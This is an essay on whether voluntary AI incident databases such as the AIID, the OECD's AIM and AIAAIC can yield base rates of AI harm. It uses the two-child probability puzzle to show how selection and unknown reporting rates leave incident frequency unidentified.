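# Can voluntary AI incident databases support base-rate estimates? Selection, reporting and the two-child problem

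## AI incident databases and how a case enters them

Public AI incident databases contain cases in which an AI system has allegedly hurt someone or come close to it, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a scammer cloning a voice to empty a bank account. Volunteers and editors, and more recently language models, compile the cases, mostly from the news. The databases now hold thousands of cases, and people want to use them to estimate how often AI causes harm and whether it is happening more. The difficulty resembles the two-child problem, a probability puzzle in which the chance that both children in a family are boys depends on how you found out that at least one of them is. Someone reading an incident database learns that a harm happened and that it came to light, and how it came to light may matter as much as the harm. The question is whether this rules out estimating the frequency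 of harm, or only some ways of doing it.

### The terms, with an example

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or is alleged to have done either. A *record* is one entry in a database. It may describe one incident, part of one, or many. *Exposure*, E, is the number of opportunities for an incident, such as conversations held or miles driven. The *base rate*, r, is the number of incidents divided by E. The *reporting probability*, p, is the chance that an incident ends up in a record.

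Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 500 of those conversations end in harm. Then E is 10 million and r is 50 per million. If one harmful conversation in fifty becomes a record, p is 0.02 and the database gains 10 records. So long as each record describes exactly one incident, the number of records to expect is

N = p × r × E

A reader of the database sees only N, which is 10. You would expect the same count if the chatbot were ten times safer (r = 5 per million) and reporting were ten times better (p = 0.2), or if the chatbot were ten times safer, ten times as many people used it and reporting stayed as bad as before. Learning E from another source would give the product of r and p, but not either one separately. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) likewise note that real counts mix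 the willingness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use.

### Three databases

The best known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says it began in late 2018, when he set out to give AI developers a shared record of things that went wrong, as aviation already had. The Partnership on AI helped at the start. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor and others founded to maintain the database, now runs it.

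Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count as an incident any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, whether the harm falls on people, on property or on the environment. The word "alleged" matters, because the editors do not judge whether each claim is true. They put five questions to a submission:

- Is there a specific event?
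- Can one identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the event, in the sense that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

This test normally excludes benchmark failures, service outages, demonstrations of attacks with no particular target, and wrong chatbot answers that no one acted on. Only some near misses qualify. A robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that senses its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

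Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and human editors decide whether to add it. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. One incident can have many reports. The data that Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in 2026. By late September 2026, the database's home page showed an incident numbered 1697. That number is an upper bound on the total, because editors retire a number when they find that two entries describe the same event.

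An OECD expert group started the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and develops it with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss that the AIID's editors would file as an incident may therefore count as a hazard in AIM, so the two databases' incident totals don't measure the same thing.

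AIM draws its entries from news coverage, not from volunteer submissions. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events tagged with an AI concept. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of an event's articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard whatever its first label was. About 1,000 AI-tagged events go through this process each day. The OECD has given two figures for the number of incidents and hazards that result, around 10 a day and around 30 a day.

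Mengesha and colleagues put AIM's size at 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Those totals include stories that fit the definition badly and count some incidents more than once. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) counted more strictly in *Whose Risks Count?* They took AIM's data as of 8 September 2026, kept only the events in which harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it, and merged the duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents that the AIID and the third database, AIAAIC, did not already cover.

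The independent initiative AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) publishes a repository of the same name. As the name suggests, the repository has a wider scope than the AIID and can include controversies that are not incidents and algorithms that are not AI. Richards and colleagues describe both databases as drawing on press and trade reports, with public submissions that editors review. *Whose Risks Count?* gives 2,872 separate incidents for the AIID and AIAAIC combined, from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID's numbering had not passed 1697 a few weeks later, so AIAAIC must hold well over a thousand incidents that the AIID lacks. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the two databases' differences in layout and level of detail among the obstacles to using them.

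All three databases are voluntary, in that they depend on people choosing to publish or submit a case. Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, and under those that do, companies report to authorities, not to these databases.

### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe entry into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Incident 1695 in the AIID is an example of a case that entered. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a woman who agreed to let AI software transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

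*Detection* requires that the harm occur and that someone be able to notice it. The patient is almost the only person who could know that the line about mushrooms was false, and she won't notice it unless she reads her notes.

*Attribution* requires that someone recognise the harm as an AI failure. This patient had consented to the software, so she knew it was being used. A patient who didn't know about it might have blamed the harm on a careless doctor and filed a complaint about the doctor instead.

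*Recording* requires that some trace of the harm survive, though it need not be a database entry yet. A medical file is a good trace unless someone corrects it without noting the change.

*Disclosure* requires that the trace reach someone who will report it. In this case, it reached ABC. Most people who find a mistake in their notes probably ask the clinic to fix it and do nothing more.

*Capture* occurs when the report enters the database. For the AIID, someone had to see the ABC story and submit it. For AIM, the story would have needed an AI tag in the news feed, and language models would then have had to classify it as an incident.

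*Scope* requires the report to fit the database's definition. This error was in a patient's file, and ABC described the patient as devastated. The editors' guide counts both psychological and reputational injury as harm. An error that stayed in a private draft would probably have failed the AIID's test.

The chance that a case becomes a record is the product of the pass rates at six filters. Each rate is the share of cases that pass a filter among those that passed all the earlier ones, so the filters don't have to be independent. The rates below are invented, for errors by medical transcription software and, as a contrast, for fatal crashes of driverless taxis.

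| Filter | Transcription errors: share passing | Left of 100,000 | Fatal robotaxi crashes: share passing | Left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.30 | 30,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Attribution | 0.50 | 15,000 | 0.95 | 95,000 |
| Recording | 0.60 | 9,000 | 1.00 | 95,000 |
| Disclosure | 0.05 | 450 | 0.95 | 90,250 |
| Capture | 0.20 | 90 | 0.90 | 81,225 |
| Scope | 0.80 | 72 | 1.00 | 81,225 |

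For the transcription errors, p is 0.00072, or about one in 1,400, and for the crashes it is 0.81. Several moderate filters can also make p small. Six filters that each pass half of the cases reaching them let through one case in 64.

The product is also sensitive to the disclosure rate. If medical transcription attracts public attention and newsrooms start asking patients about it, so that disclosure rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the number of records doubles from 72 to 144 even though the quality of the software hasn't changed.

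The probability p that an incident enters the database varies by type of incident. Suppose a year has 100,000 transcription errors and 50 fatal crashes. At the invented rates, the database would receive 72 records of the errors and about 41 of the crashes. Crashes would then make up over a third of the records but only about one in 2,000 of the incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues rank kinds of cases by how likely they are to reach a database, though they rely on judgement and don't estimate what share of cases passes each stage. Near the top are a fatal autonomous vehicle collision that a regulator investigates and an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral until the company issues a statement. In the middle are cases that people can detect and document but that stall at attribution or disclosure, such as algorithmic bias that surfaces through a lawsuit. Near the bottom is a credit-scoring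 model, in a country where English is not the main language, that marks people down for living in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal, and refusals are normal. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Yet such a model could harm far more people than any single crash.

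The AI Incident Database's editors control the scope filter and have changed it. The database describes its criteria as adaptive, with editors accepting or rejecting reports under "a growing rule set". Under the October 2026 version of the guide, for instance, editors may enter a coordinated campaign as one incident and also enter some of its component events separately. The same harms in a year could therefore produce different numbers of records under the old and new rules.

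### Who does the selecting

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says the database should be treated as representative of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to have covered them. To collect the first batch, a research assistant started with links gathered by two earlier compilers, took keywords from them, searched Google for those keywords, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. The early database was therefore partly a sample of what Google ranked highly for those keywords.

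Since then, a small number of people have submitted most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues report 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932, or 84%, came from 123 named contributors. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but the distribution was very uneven. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of submitters had filed hundreds of reports each while most had filed just one, and that the most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

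How submitters look for incidents affects which ones enter the database. Most of those who corresponded with the AIID find cases passively, when an article they are reading happens to describe an incident. Some set up keyword alerts, run searches or use translation tools. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they kept looking for articles on an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much press coverage it received.

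Contributors' individual interests can affect the totals. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and warned that the cluster might exist because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. Something similar may have happened in September 2026. Two of the five incidents then on the AIID's home page concerned American police officers who had used Flock licence-plate readers to track women they were involved with, and the news story behind one dated from October 2022. Since that case was almost four years old, the appearance of both in one week looks more like the result of somebody following up a theme than of a burst of misconduct that month.

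Where the records give both dates, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date under which a database lists an incident is a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for a quarter of incidents. Linking the harm to AI can cause the delay. A knife attack on three small boys in Zürich in October 2024, also shown on the same home page, entered the database nearly two years later, when Swiss coverage of the trial reported that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it.

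That Zürich story was in German, which makes it an exception. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's sources as almost exclusively English-language media, and add that only a very small fraction of the incidents the press covers reach the database. Before anyone submits a report, the press has already favoured surprising and controversial stories. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be over-represented, and harm inside private organisations, harm to marginalised groups and harm through routine administration to be under-represented. They warn researchers against using incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure. These expectations come from people who handle the material daily and are probably right, but they are not measurements of the size of the bias.

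AIM does not use volunteers, so their personal interests don't affect which events it includes. It relies more on the press instead, so an event never enters the feed if no outlet covers it or if the coverage doesn't mention AI.

The people who know most about AI failures work at the companies that build and deploy the systems, and they contribute almost nothing to incident databases. McGregor had hoped that companies would share incident data, but after eight years he concedes that they have not. He attributes this to legal risk. Under American tort law, a plaintiff must establish a harm to win damages, and in discovery the plaintiff's lawyer can demand a company's internal account of what its product did to someone. The incentive to withhold such data has been getting stronger. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand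 further suits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor notes that companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purpose without being labelled as records of harm, but companies don't share these either.

Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. They had tagged 163 by March 2025. Richards and colleagues read these and found that only five were official, proactive responses. None appeared to have come to the database directly from a company.

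Documents that companies must publish are selective too, but they favour risks that might cost the company money rather than the newsworthy incidents that the press favours. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks, and face liability if they mislead them. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 18,229 filings from 328 such companies to incidents from the three databases by type of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

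The same study gives the best available picture of whose incidents fill the databases. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 matched incidents. Some of that concentration comes from the matching, which leaves out every organisation without SEC filings. Of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, 6,771 involve no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, one of the organisations left out, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Misuse is also underrepresented in the matched incidents, at 8% compared with 43% of the full collection, largely because the coders could name no company or other organisation as provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases.

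Allmendinger and colleagues state as a limitation that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Their 76% figure does not establish this, because the five companies put AI in front of so many people that they would have a large share of the incidents even if every incident were recorded. Showing that they are over-represented would require knowing their share of all incidents, recorded or not.

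## The two-child problem: why the answer depends on how the case was found

Nobody knows the true number of AI incidents, so it is hard to see how selection affects a database. The effect is easier to work out in the two-child problem, where the true mix of families is known and only the *selection procedure* is unspecified. This is the process that determines which cases an observer sees and in what form.

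### Gardner's puzzle and his correction

In his May 1959 column on recreational mathematics in *Scientific American*, Martin Gardner asked readers about two fathers. Mr Jones has two children, and the older is a girl. What is the probability that both are girls? Mr Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? The usual assumptions are that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and that each child's sex is independent of the other's.

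Jones's older child is a girl, and his younger child is equally likely to be a girl or a boy, so the probability that both are girls is 1/2. For Smith, Gardner listed four equally likely families, with the older child first: boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl. Smith has at least one boy, which rules out girl-girl. One of the three remaining families has two boys, so Gardner's answer was 1/3.

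Many readers wrote in to say that the answer depends on how one learned about the boy, and Gardner (1959) agreed in *Probability and Ambiguity*, his column for October of that year. He compared the puzzle to an older one of Joseph Bertrand's, which asks for the probability that a chord drawn "at random" in a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 depending on how you draw the chord, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the method. Gardner now thought that the question about Mr Smith's children also had no answer until someone specified how we learned about the boy.

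Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, complains that far more people know the 1/3 solution than know that Gardner took it back. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), a paper on programming with uncertain probabilities, still introduces the problem with 1/3 as the answer of "classic probability" and does not specify how anyone knows about the boy.

### Two procedures and four families

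Gardner described two procedures, which Khovanova calls *boy-centred* and *gender-neutral*. In the boy-centred procedure, someone picks a family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy. In the gender-neutral procedure, someone picks a family at random from all two-child families, and an informant then says "at least one is a boy" if both children are boys, or "at least one is a girl" if both are girls. If the family has one of each, the informant picks a child at random and names that child's sex.

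Both procedures can lead to the report that Mr Smith has at least one boy. Here is how many of 400 families would fit that report under each procedure.

| Older child | Younger child | Families | Fit the report, boy-centred | Fit the report, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Boy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Boy | Girl | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Girl | Boy | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Girl | Girl | 100 | 0 | 0 |
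| Total | | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Share with two boys | | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The columns differ only because of the 100 mixed families whose informant happened to say "girl". In both, the report rules out two girls. But under the gender-neutral procedure the three remaining combinations are no longer equally likely, because a family with two boys was certain to produce the report, while a mixed family had only an even chance of doing so.

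In *Variations on the two-child problem*, Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023) simulated ten million random families, kept those with at least one boy, and found that 33.326% of them had two boys. This confirms the arithmetic of the boy-centred column, but it can't show that the column is the right one, because the programmer has to decide which families to keep before running the program. Börgers and Nour Eddine acknowledge this, and say that the textbook answer rests on a tacit assumption about how you got your information.

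### The general formula

Let q be the chance that a mixed family produces the report "at least one is a boy". Suppose for now that a family with two boys always produces it and a family with two girls never does. A quarter of families have two boys and half are mixed, so by Bayes' rule

P(two boys | report) = (1/4) / (1/4 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + 2q)

The chance of two boys is 1/3 when q = 1 (the boy-centred answer), 1/2 when q = 1/2 (the gender-neutral answer) and 1 when q = 0. Khovanova has an example for the last case too: a father who doesn't care for boys and who, if he has one of each, mentions only his daughter. If he says he has at least one boy, he has no daughter, so both children are boys. Values in between are just as possible. If fathers of mixed families mention the boy 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the chance of two boys is about 0.38.

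The formula never goes below 1/3, but that is only because of the supposition that two-boy families always produce the report. Khovanova also imagines a father who likes to brag about his sons. With two boys he would say "I have two boys", so when he says "at least one is a boy" the chance that he has two is zero. To cover him, let s be the chance that a two-boy family produces the report. Then

P(two boys | report) = s / (s + 2q)

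and any answer from 0 to 1 is possible.

In this version, the answer depends only on the ratio of s to q. It is 1/2 whether two-boy families always produce the report and mixed families do so half the time, or the chances are 2% and 1%. Even if reports are very rare, a listener can still judge the mix of families behind them correctly. The listener can get the mix wrong when one kind of family is less likely than the other to produce a report and the listener doesn't know by how much.

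### A father on a walk

Gardner's informant, who flips a mental coin before he speaks, is a bit artificial. Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) considered a more natural case in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*. You know that Smith has two children, and you meet him walking with a boy he introduces as his son. How likely is it that his other child is also a boy?

Most people say 1/2, and they are right if Smith chose at random which child to take along. A father of two boys who takes one child for a walk will always be seen with a boy, while a father of a boy and a girl will be out with his daughter half the time. Seeing Smith with a boy therefore makes the two-boy family more likely than either of the mixed ones. People who mistakenly answer 1/3 start with four equally likely families, rule out girl-girl, and assume that the remaining three are still equally likely.

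If Smith lived somewhere that fathers always took a son along rather than a daughter, the answer would be 1/3, because you would meet a boy whenever the family had one. Börgers and Nour Eddine give an everyday example with the same structure. At a parents' meeting, the principal asks all families with boys to go to room 333, and Smith gets up. Every father with a boy gets up, so you learn only that Smith has at least one.

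Bar-Hillel and Falk's general rule is that the probability space, the list of possibilities we assign probabilities to, must represent both the outcome and the statistical experiment that produced it. For the walk, the list must split "boy-girl" into "boy-girl, and he took the boy" and "boy-girl, and he took the girl".

In *Conditional Probabilities* (1986), Falk warned against conditioning on something inferred from an observation instead of on the observation itself. She held that we should ask "not only what we know but also how do we know it". In a real case she came across, a woman was expecting twins. Two boys, two girls and one of each are about equally likely for twins, because identical twins share a sex, which makes mixed pairs less common than among ordinary siblings. A laboratory tested cells from the amniotic sac of one twin, taken at random, and found a boy. The chance of two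 boys was then 2/3, because two boys would always give that result and a mixed pair would give it only half the time. The naive answer in this case is 1/2, which comes from using only the inference that the twins are not both girls.

### A boy born on a Tuesday

A report usually contains more than one fact, and the case may have been selected for any of them. In 2010 Gary Foshee told a gathering of Gardner enthusiasts that he had two children, one of them a boy born on a Tuesday, and asked for the probability that he had two boys. The answer that circulated was 13/27, or about 0.48, which surprised people because the day of the week seems irrelevant.

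The answer 13/27 comes from counting. A child can be of either sex and born on any of seven days, which makes 14 kinds of child and 196 equally likely pairs. Of these pairs, 27 include a boy born on a Tuesday: 14 are a Tuesday boy with a sister, and 13 are two boys. Two-boy families make up nearly half of the 27 because they have two chances to include a Tuesday boy.

Khovanova shows that 13/27 is right only if somebody went looking for boys born on a Tuesday. If you stop a random father of two and ask whether he has a son born on a Tuesday, and he says yes, the probability that both children are boys is 13/27. If he instead picks one of his children by a coin flip and tells you it is a boy born on a Tuesday, having been ready to report whatever sex and day applied, the probability is 1/2. If you keep stopping fathers of two until you find one with a son, then ask what day his son was born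 (if he has two sons, he picks one at random), and he says Tuesday, it is 1/3. In the last two cases Tuesday doesn't affect the answer, because he was going to name some day whatever happened.

The blog post *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* makes the same complaint about Foshee's version. The evidence is that Foshee said these words, so the solver needs a model of what else he might have said.

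### Is the puzzle simply ill-posed?

In 1986, Nathan argued against Bar-Hillel and Falk that the puzzle was never a mathematical problem. He thought they had wrongly applied mathematics to problems that suffer from "ambiguous informalities", and that one should make sure a problem has a unique formal solution before trying to solve it. On this view, the calculation is easy if the wording specifies the procedure and there is no solution if it doesn't, so no paradox remains in either case.

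Bar-Hillel (1989), in *How To Solve Probability Teasers*, replied that real-life problems seldom come in a form that guarantees a unique solution, and that Nathan said little about how to put them in that form. She thought it more useful to learn where solvers tend to go wrong.

Nathan is right about Gardner's wording. The answer depends on an unknown, q, so reasoning alone cannot reduce it to a number. But I would not drop the problem there, as he does, because the ambiguity often comes from not knowing a fact about the world, and sometimes someone can find that fact out.

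The twins' mother can ask the laboratory how it took the cells. Khovanova suggests choosing the procedure yourself, for example by asking a random father a yes-or-no question, which leaves no ambiguity. If neither is possible, you can still use the formula to see which missing fact would determine the answer.

### When you can ignore the procedure

Keeping track of everything an informant might have said is tedious, and often nobody knows the probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* sets out the condition under which one can skip this step and still get the right answer.

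They distinguish two lists of possibilities. The *naive space* contains only the states of the world, which here are the four families. The *sophisticated space* contains pairs, each made up of a state of the world and what the observer is told in it. For the gender-neutral procedure there are six pairs:

| Family | Report | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Boy-boy | "At least one boy" | 1/4 |
| Boy-girl | "At least one boy" | 1/8 |
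| Boy-girl | "At least one girl" | 1/8 |
| Girl-boy | "At least one boy" | 1/8 |
| Girl-boy | "At least one girl" | 1/8 |
| Girl-girl | "At least one girl" | 1/4 |

In the sophisticated space, you keep the three rows with the report you heard. Their probabilities add up to 1/2, and boy-boy contributes 1/4, which is half of that total, so the chance of two boys is 1/2. In the naive space, you cross out girl-girl and get 1/3.

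The two methods agree if the report satisfies a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*. (A report is "coarse" in that it leaves several states of the world open.) Let U be the set of states that a report leaves open, and assume that reports are always true. The condition is that

P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′)

for every two states w and w′ in U that have a probability above zero. In words, the report was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. It need not have been likely. If this holds, you can ignore how the report arose and simply cross out what it excludes. If it fails, crossing out gives the wrong probability for at least one of the remaining states.

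Under the boy-centred procedure, the chance of the report is 1 in each of the three families with a boy. The chances are equal, so the condition holds and 1/3 is correct. Under the gender-neutral procedure, the chances are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the condition fails. In the general formula, the condition is s = q, which makes s / (s + 2q) equal to 1/3 however small s and q are.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed only when the possible reports don't overlap. A yes-or-no question is safe because no family fits both "yes, at least one boy" and "no, none". "At least one boy" and "at least one girl" overlap, because mixed families fit both. If two overlapping reports both sometimes occur, the condition can't hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. Suppose that fathers of mixed families always mention the boy. Then "at least one boy" satisfies the condition,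 but "at least one girl" comes only from fathers of two girls. The chance of two girls after that report is 1, so a listener who just crosses out boy-boy and answers 1/3 is wrong.

Overlapping reports don't bias the estimate if something unrelated to the family decides which question gets asked. For example, you could flip a coin to decide whether to ask Smith "do you have a boy?" or "do you have a girl?". If he says yes to the question about boys, the chance that both children are boys is 1/3.

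The gender-neutral procedure also uses a coin, but to pick a child instead of a question. If the coin picks the older child and you hear "the older one is a boy", two families remain, each was equally likely to give that report, and the answer is 1/2, as it was for Mr Jones. The same is true for the younger child. The families stop being equally likely to give the report only when the informant reduces both reports to "at least one is a boy". A two-boy family then gives that report whichever child the coin picks, but a mixed family gives it only if the coin picks the boy. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) includes a version in which you meet one of the neighbours' two children, a toddler and a teenager, and she is a girl. Whichever one you met, you learned more than "at least one is a girl", and the chance of two girls is 1/2.

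You cannot tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof of this by Gill, van der Laan and Robins. For example, the gender-neutral procedure violates the condition and would lead half of all fathers to say "at least one boy" and half to say "at least one girl". The reports would be the same if half the fathers had two boys and half had two girls, but then the condition would hold. We can rule out the second case only because we already know that some families have a boy and a girl.

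Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds fairly rarely and that the naive shortcut is likely to mislead. They allow that the condition often holds in some standard statistical work, such as studies with missing data where the cause of the gaps was unrelated to the missing values.

### What people answer

Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004), gave the puzzle to 122 business students at Duke University who had recently studied conditional probability. Sixty read that Mr Smith says he has two children, at least one of them a boy, and had to give the probability that the other is a boy. The remaining 62 read that he says he has two children and "it is not the case that they are both girls", and had to give the probability that both are boys.

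| Answer | "The other child" wording | "Both children" wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 85% | 39% |
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 3.3% | 24% |

Fox and Levav propose that people split the possibilities into cases that look interchangeable, exclude the ones they can, and count the rest. "The other child" suggests two cases, boy or girl, while "both children" suggests four, one of which can be excluded. The students who answered 1/4 probably counted four cases and forgot to exclude one.

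The experiment is good evidence that wording changes how people divide up the possibilities. It is weaker evidence that they reason badly, because Fox and Levav count 1/3 as the correct answer to both versions. Mr Smith knows the sex of both his children and decides what to say about them, so if he is the gender-neutral sort of father, the 85% were right. Fox and Levav had moved on from the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door, partly because the host knows more than the contestant and can choose what to reveal. They thought the children problem did not have this drawback.

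The two statements may not be equivalent as evidence. Hardly anyone would volunteer that his children are not both girls. It sounds like a reply to the question "Are they both girls?", and if it is, 1/3 is correct. Some of the students who changed their answer with the wording may have been responding sensibly to a different implication about how the information was obtained, although we can't tell from Fox and Levav's data how many did.

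### A survey of readers

*Readers Question Marilyn's Answer regarding Probability of Boys* (Weiner, 1996) reproduces a version of the two-child problem by Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*. A woman and a man each have two children. At least one of the woman's children is a boy, and the man's older child is a boy. Vos Savant said that the chance of having two boys was about 1/3 for the woman and about 1/2 for the man. When readers disputed this, she asked women with exactly two children, at least one of them a boy, to write in. Of the 17,946 responses, 35.9% reported two boys.

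That is much closer to 1/3 than to 1/2, but she had already chosen the procedure by asking for every family with at least one boy, which is the boy-centred rule. Such a survey can confirm what follows from the rule, but not whether the rule applies to a woman about whom "we know" that she has a boy.

The responses were also voluntary, so the survey had its own selection procedure. In the general formula, s becomes the chance that an eligible mother of two boys writes in, and q the chance that an eligible mother of one boy and one girl does. Most eligible mothers presumably never wrote in, but that alone does not bias the result. If 1% of each group reply, the share with two boys is the same as if everyone had. Treating 35.9% as the share among all such families assumes that the two groups were equally likely to write in.

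The response rates may not have been quite equal. With nearly 18,000 responses, chance alone would rarely move the result more than about 0.7 percentage points from the true share, and 35.9% is 2.6 points above 1/3. About half of that gap arises because some 106 boys are born for every 100 girls, which raises the expected share to 34.6%. The rest could be because mothers of two boys were about 6% more likely to write in, or because the sexes of siblings are not quite independent, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

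A 6% difference hardly matters here. But if mothers of two boys had been twice as likely to reply, the survey would have given a share of about 1/2, which would have seemed to support vos Savant's critics even though the families were the same. We can rule this out only because birth records already give a good estimate of the share she was trying to measure.

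## Whether the same lesson limits incident rates

AI harm has no equivalent of the birth records that can be used to check vos Savant's survey. One can argue that a database's count can't give a base rate.

1. A record exists only if an incident happened and someone reported it.
2. The expected number of records is therefore N = E × r × p.
3. The reporting probability p is unknown, and it varies with the kind of incident.
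4. So N fixes only the product r × p, even for someone who knows E, and r is not identified. (Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would fix it exactly.)

### What an unknown p does to the numbers

Suppose a database holds 12 records about a system that people used 10 million times in a year.

| Reporting probability | Incidents | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
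| 1 | 12 | 1.2 per million uses |
| 1/10 | 120 | 12 per million uses |
| 1/100 | 1,200 | 120 per million uses |
| 1/10,000 | 120,000 | 12 per thousand uses |

The 12 records are consistent with a rate of 12 incidents per million uses or 12 per thousand. Someone who used the system once a day would expect an incident about every 230 years at the lower rate and about every 12 weeks at the higher one.

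Comparing two systems can go wrong too, even if both have the same exposure.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share reported | 1% | 20% |
| Records | 10 | 20 |

Going by the records, B is twice as dangerous as A. In fact A is ten times as dangerous as B. System A might be software that screens job applicants, who seldom learn why they failed, and B a delivery robot that knocks people over in the street. With equal exposure,

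N(A) / N(B) = [r(A) / r(B)] × [p(A) / p(B)] = 10 × 1/20 = 1/2

The order flips whenever reporting rates differ by a larger factor than harm does, and in the opposite direction. This is very close to the two-child problem. If you draw one of the 30 records at random, the chance that it concerns A is 1/3, although A caused ten of every eleven incidents. As with the two kinds of family, low reporting doesn't distort the comparison if it is equally low for both. Someone who knew the reporting rates of 1% and 20% could correct the distortion by weighting the records, but the records don't contain those rates.

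### Whether the premises hold

An entry in an incident database does not always represent one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three were composite stories, such as one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories. In AIM, the researchers found 77 matches for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates. AIM groups articles within a rolling four-day window,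 so later coverage of an event can create a second entry.

A more accurate equation would be N = E × r × p × k + f, where k is the average number of records per reported incident and f is the number of records that don't correspond to any particular incident. A researcher can estimate k and most of f by reading the records, as Mengesha and colleagues did, although reading won't always show whether an alleged incident took place. These corrections are worth making before counting incidents, but they don't help estimate p.

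The second premise only requires p to be the average chance that an incident is recorded. The expected number of records is the sum of the individual chances, so the equation holds even though incidents differ in how likely they are to come to light and one story can prompt a newspaper to look for more.

Under the usual statistical model, the month-to-month variation in counts does not reveal p either. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes that model in two steps. The true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent rare events, with mean λ (here E × r). Each event then has a chance p of becoming a report. The number of reports therefore also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λ × p, so the distribution of counts depends only on that product. If one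 pair (r, p) fits the data, then 10r and p/10 fit exactly as well, provided that 10r is no more than 1. Brennan and colleagues point out that perfect reporting (p = 1) is always among the solutions, and a reader who takes a database's count at face value is assuming it.

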